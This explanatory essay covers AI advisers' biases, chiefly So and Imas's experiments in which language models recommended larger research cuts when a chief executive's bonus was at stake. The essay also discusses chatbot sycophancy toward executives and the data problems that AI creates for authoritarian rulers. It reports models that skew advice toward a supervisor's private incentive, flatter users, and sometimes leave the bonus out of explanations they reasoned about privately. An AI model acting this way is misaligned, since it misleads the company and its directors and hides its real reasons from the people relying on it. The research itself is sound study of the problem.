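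The result also depends on the choice of models. Under the chief executive, five of the eight models cut between 9.5 and 18.8 points more when the bonus was at stake, but OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no increase. After pilot trials, So and Imas chose some models that they expected to respond and some that they did not, so the average is weak evidence about AI systems in general. Several of the eight were also small or old, although the paper calls them all frontier models. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was a year old when the main trials ran in April 2026.

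### Loyalty or a liking for targets

The exact sums the models recommended give better evidence that the bonus affected the advice. A model could close the $30,000 gap exactly by keeping $45,000 of the research budget. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended exactly $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials when his bonus was at stake, and never when it was safe. Models that reported to the auditor did so in 13 of 320 trials when the bonus was at stake, and never when it was safe. For the marketing campaign, when the bonus was at stake, models recommended the matching sum of $50,000 16 times under the chief executive and once under the auditor. This analysis, which So and Imas call exploratory, needs repeating on new data.

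In a follow-up with four of the models, the adviser always reported to the chief executive, but in some trials the bonus belonged to another executive. The threat of a missed bonus raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive would lose it and by 4.2 points when the other executive would. The effect was larger for the chief executive in all four models (one-sided p = 0.008). This result supports loyalty to the boss as an explanation better than the main experiment does.

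However, a third version of the follow-up had no bonus. Instead, the company would miss the earnings forecast it had given its shareholders, and the models' cuts rose by 13.6 points. The models may therefore respond to any target that looks like the company's own, and a chief executive's target looks more like one than a colleague's does. By following their advice, the company would still lose a promising research programme, but the cause would be a misunderstanding of its interests rather than loyalty to the boss.

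Another follow-up gave the models the future value the company would lose by ending the research, from $70,000 to $400,000. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor grew to 7.8 points, most of which came from extra caution under the auditor. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the auditor cut 6.9 points less, while those that reported to the chief executive hardly changed their advice (an increase of 0.9 points). The 7.8-point figure excludes DeepSeek R1, which moved strongly the other way. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

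The models' explanations did not reliably reveal the bias. In one trial, a model reasoned before answering that ending the research would earn the chief executive his bonus, but that the bonus should not be the main consideration. Its explanation to him recommended ending the research because of the chemist's departure and pressure on margins, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas point out that this omission does not prove the model was hiding its reasons, because a short explanation always leaves something out. Other models openly gave the bonus as a reason for the cut.

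Loyalty capture and yes-man psychosis also mislead different people. The chief executive in these trials never gave an opinion for the models to repeat, and he might know that a cut was bad for the company. The directors are more likely to be misled if he presents the recommendation to them as independent analysis. The trials by So and Imas did not include human analysts, who have careers to think about and might have favoured him more.

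### Instructions that reduced the bias

So and Imas added an instruction to the prompts of models that reported to the chief executive. The table shows the results for four models. Without the instruction, their cuts rose by 9.7 points when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. A negative figure means this effect grew with the instruction.

| Instruction added | Reduction in the effect (points) | 90% interval |
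|---|---|---|
| An independent auditor will review your recommendation | −1.4 | −7.0 to 4.4 |
| State any conflicts of interest first | 2.4 | −3.0 to 7.8 |
| Consider all stakeholders, not only your supervisor | −0.6 | −5.7 to 4.6 |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence you | 7.8 | 3.7 to 11.8 |

Only the last instruction clearly helped, and even then an effect of 1.9 points remained. The comparison is imperfect because So and Imas collected the original answers in April and the answers to this instruction in July. The instruction also requires somebody to know about the conflict and write it into the prompt, which the chief executive may not want to do. A board could instead do what So and Imas suggest and give the model the same decision with and without the supervisor's private incentive, to see whether the advice changes.

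### Executives who ask AI for advice

Many executives say they already take advice from AI, though most of the figures come from companies that sell AI or advise on it. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60 per cent of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* cites a study by the software company SAP, in which 74 per cent of senior executives trusted AI's advice more than advice from family and friends.

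Some executives may be exaggerating their use of AI. IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* quotes Amar Bhidé, a professor at Columbia University, who thinks chief executives "fib" about using AI because they want to look forward-thinking or have AI products to sell. The surveys also do not show how often executives follow the advice they get.

An executive's wording can affect how much a chatbot agrees with him. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects and turned each into statements of the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two of these models graded the answers for sycophancy. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores were higher when the user said he believed the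 claim than when he only stated it, and highest when he said he was convinced of it.

Part of this difference is almost automatic, since a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Still, it is a problem for leaders, who often bring a chatbot a plan they already believe in. TechTarget gives the example of an executive who asks a chatbot to explain why selling a division is correct, instead of asking it to compare selling with keeping it.

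Dubois and colleagues also found that telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. They tested hobbies, relationships and health, so it is uncertain how much this would help with business decisions.

Careful wording of a prompt will not help much when a chatbot has only one side of a story. TechTarget describes an executive who calls a colleague obstructive and asks how to deal with him. The chatbot has no independent record of the meetings or the executive's own behaviour, and it may recommend disciplinary action against someone who only criticised a bad strategy. An AI adviser could thus help a leader remove his remaining critics.

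Agreeable advice can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered participants and tended to argue for what they were already inclined to do, but on average its advice moved them away from their first inclination. Most experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this. More sycophantic advice moved participants less, and they did not prefer it.

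This is probably because the advice also contained information. Suppose a chief executive expects sales to grow by 20 per cent, but the evidence supports 8 per cent. A chatbot that moves its answer halfway towards her opinion will give a figure of 14. If she averages this with her own figure, she gets 17, which is better than 20. An honest answer of 8 would have brought her down to 14. Asking a flattering chatbot is therefore better than asking nobody, but worse than asking a finance director who would have said 8.

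A chatbot can also be too optimistic without flattering anyone. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models forecasting stock returns overestimated how far recent trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. An optimistic executive would welcome such a forecast, and asking a question instead of stating his opinion would not correct it.

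TechTarget recommends that leaders write down their own view before consulting AI, ask it for the opposite case in a separate session, and assign a senior colleague to challenge the premise. The colleague matters most, provided he really disagrees and is not just playing devil's advocate.

### Chief executives and "AI psychosis"

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues that executives also misjudge AI itself. On 24 May 2026 he wrote that chief executives were "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", according to it-daily. He thinks they are too far from the detailed work that makes AI useful. An executive asks for a contract and sees a clean document appear, but somebody else has to check its terms and connect it with the company's earlier contracts. Levie's term for the part the executive sees is the "happy path".

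He uses "psychosis" even more loosely than it is used in the chatbot cases, to mean ordinary overconfidence. The effect resembles that of Mao's staged tours of the countryside, but here nobody has to flatter the executive or stage anything.

*Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* (Angelo, 2026) connects Levie's remark with job cuts. It cites a Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Of those that had tried out AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent reported cutting staff, whether or not the technology was paying off. The executives could have overrated AI, or they could have wanted to save money anyway and used AI as a respectable excuse, a practice that OpenAI's Sam Altman and others call "AI washing".

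Chief executives who privately doubt AI may also spend heavily on it to keep their jobs. TechTarget cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG in which half of chief executives thought that keeping their jobs depended on a successful AI strategy. The job cuts therefore do not prove that anybody was deluded, because the executives may have doubted AI or cut jobs for other reasons.

Levie also has a commercial interest. Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job* reports that he expects AI agents to increase the number of workers using business software, which his company, Box, sells. He advises chief executives to use AI heavily so that they discover how much work remains. This should correct any belief that AI can produce contracts without human work. It is less likely to protect them from flattery, because a flattered user may not notice anything wrong.

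### Dictators who learn from frightened people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, would favour tyrants. Farrell (2023) recalls in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that he wrote a reply because this claim irritated him. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), the resulting essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, argues that machine learning could leave dictators more ignorant than before.

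A democratic government learns about its mistakes from voters, journalists and the opposition, even if they are often wrong or unfair. A dictator who silences them has to rely on substitutes such as growth figures, which local officials manipulate. Machine learning looks like a better way for him to find out what people think without letting them vote or argue.

But the software has to learn from what frightened people write and what frightened officials record. The leader's ideology also affects what officials ask it to look for and how they interpret its results. Farrell and colleagues give the example of police who train software on arrest records to find likely dissidents. The software points them towards the groups they already suspect, so they make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to prove the software right. This can happen in democracies too, but people there can complain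 in public. In a dictatorship, the officials may share the software's bias and never notice it.

A hypothetical example shows how silence can mislead a ruler. In one province, 30 per cent of people are unhappy with him, but only a tenth of them say so online because they are afraid. In another, 10 per cent are unhappy and half of them say so. Software that counts complaints will put the unhappy at 3 per cent in the first province and 5 per cent in the second, and so wrongly rank the second as more troublesome. Collecting a hundred times as much data would reduce the random error in each figure about tenfold, but would not correct for the unhappy people who stay silent.

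Farrell had called the idea "no more than a plausible conjecture" in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, three years before the essay. The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested part of it. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment using data on censorship in China, in which AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. This supports the claim that repression removes useful information from the data, but it does not show that a ruler took advice from such a system or believed it.

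Data from abroad may partly solve the ruler's problem. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* notes that information from democracies can improve AI that dictatorships use for repression. Software trained on the complaints of people who can speak freely might recognise a veiled complaint from people who cannot, but it still could not count opinions that nobody posts.

Even with good data, a ruler must make a difficult choice about how readily the software should flag people for police action, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). If 10,000 people in a region of 10 million are plotting against him, a sensitive setting that catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would give the police a list of 9,000 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 10,000 people but miss half of the plotters. The article argues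 that rulers therefore swing between harsh and lenient settings, and that the harsh periods could create new enemies and give people more reason to hide what they think.

### Could AI get around fearful officials?

Farrell's conjecture opposed a common belief in Washington that machine learning was solving dictatorships' old difficulty in gathering information. That belief is most reasonable for things a machine can measure without asking anyone. If Beijing had had software in 1958 that estimated harvests from satellite images, it might have had a figure within weeks, and the communes' boasts might have mattered much less.

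Much of what a government needs to know, however, reaches its computers only if somebody enters it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases. Farrell and colleagues write that when Covid-19 appeared in late 2019, officials in Wuhan did not use it. Instead, the officials punished doctors who raised the alarm and, until an important local political meeting was over, insisted that there were no new cases. The reporting system was not AI, but an AI system that relied on its records would have missed the outbreak too.

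Officials can also change real conditions just to improve the measurements. Xi Jinping, China's leader, promoted his campaign against rural poverty as a success for big data and AI. According to the same essay, some officials met their targets by forcing poor people out of remote villages and into crowded city flats, where some of them became poor again. A system that counted people still living in poor villages would have recorded these moves as progress. Xi came to worry about rigid numerical targets.

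A ruler who replaces his statisticians with AI still depends on the people who choose its data and write its instructions, who have the same reasons to please him as the statisticians did. If loyalty capture is real, the system might be biased in his favor even when those people are not.

*Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that AI systems are already beginning to influence governments' decisions about going to war. Trump had reportedly been warned about the Strait of Hormuz before the attack on Iran, so a better AI adviser would have had little to add on that point. It could do more for leaders who never receive a warning. For example, software with access to the engineers' charts and memos could have shown their objections to the senior officials who approved the Challenger launch. But staff may put less in writing if they know that a program passes their memos to senior leaders.
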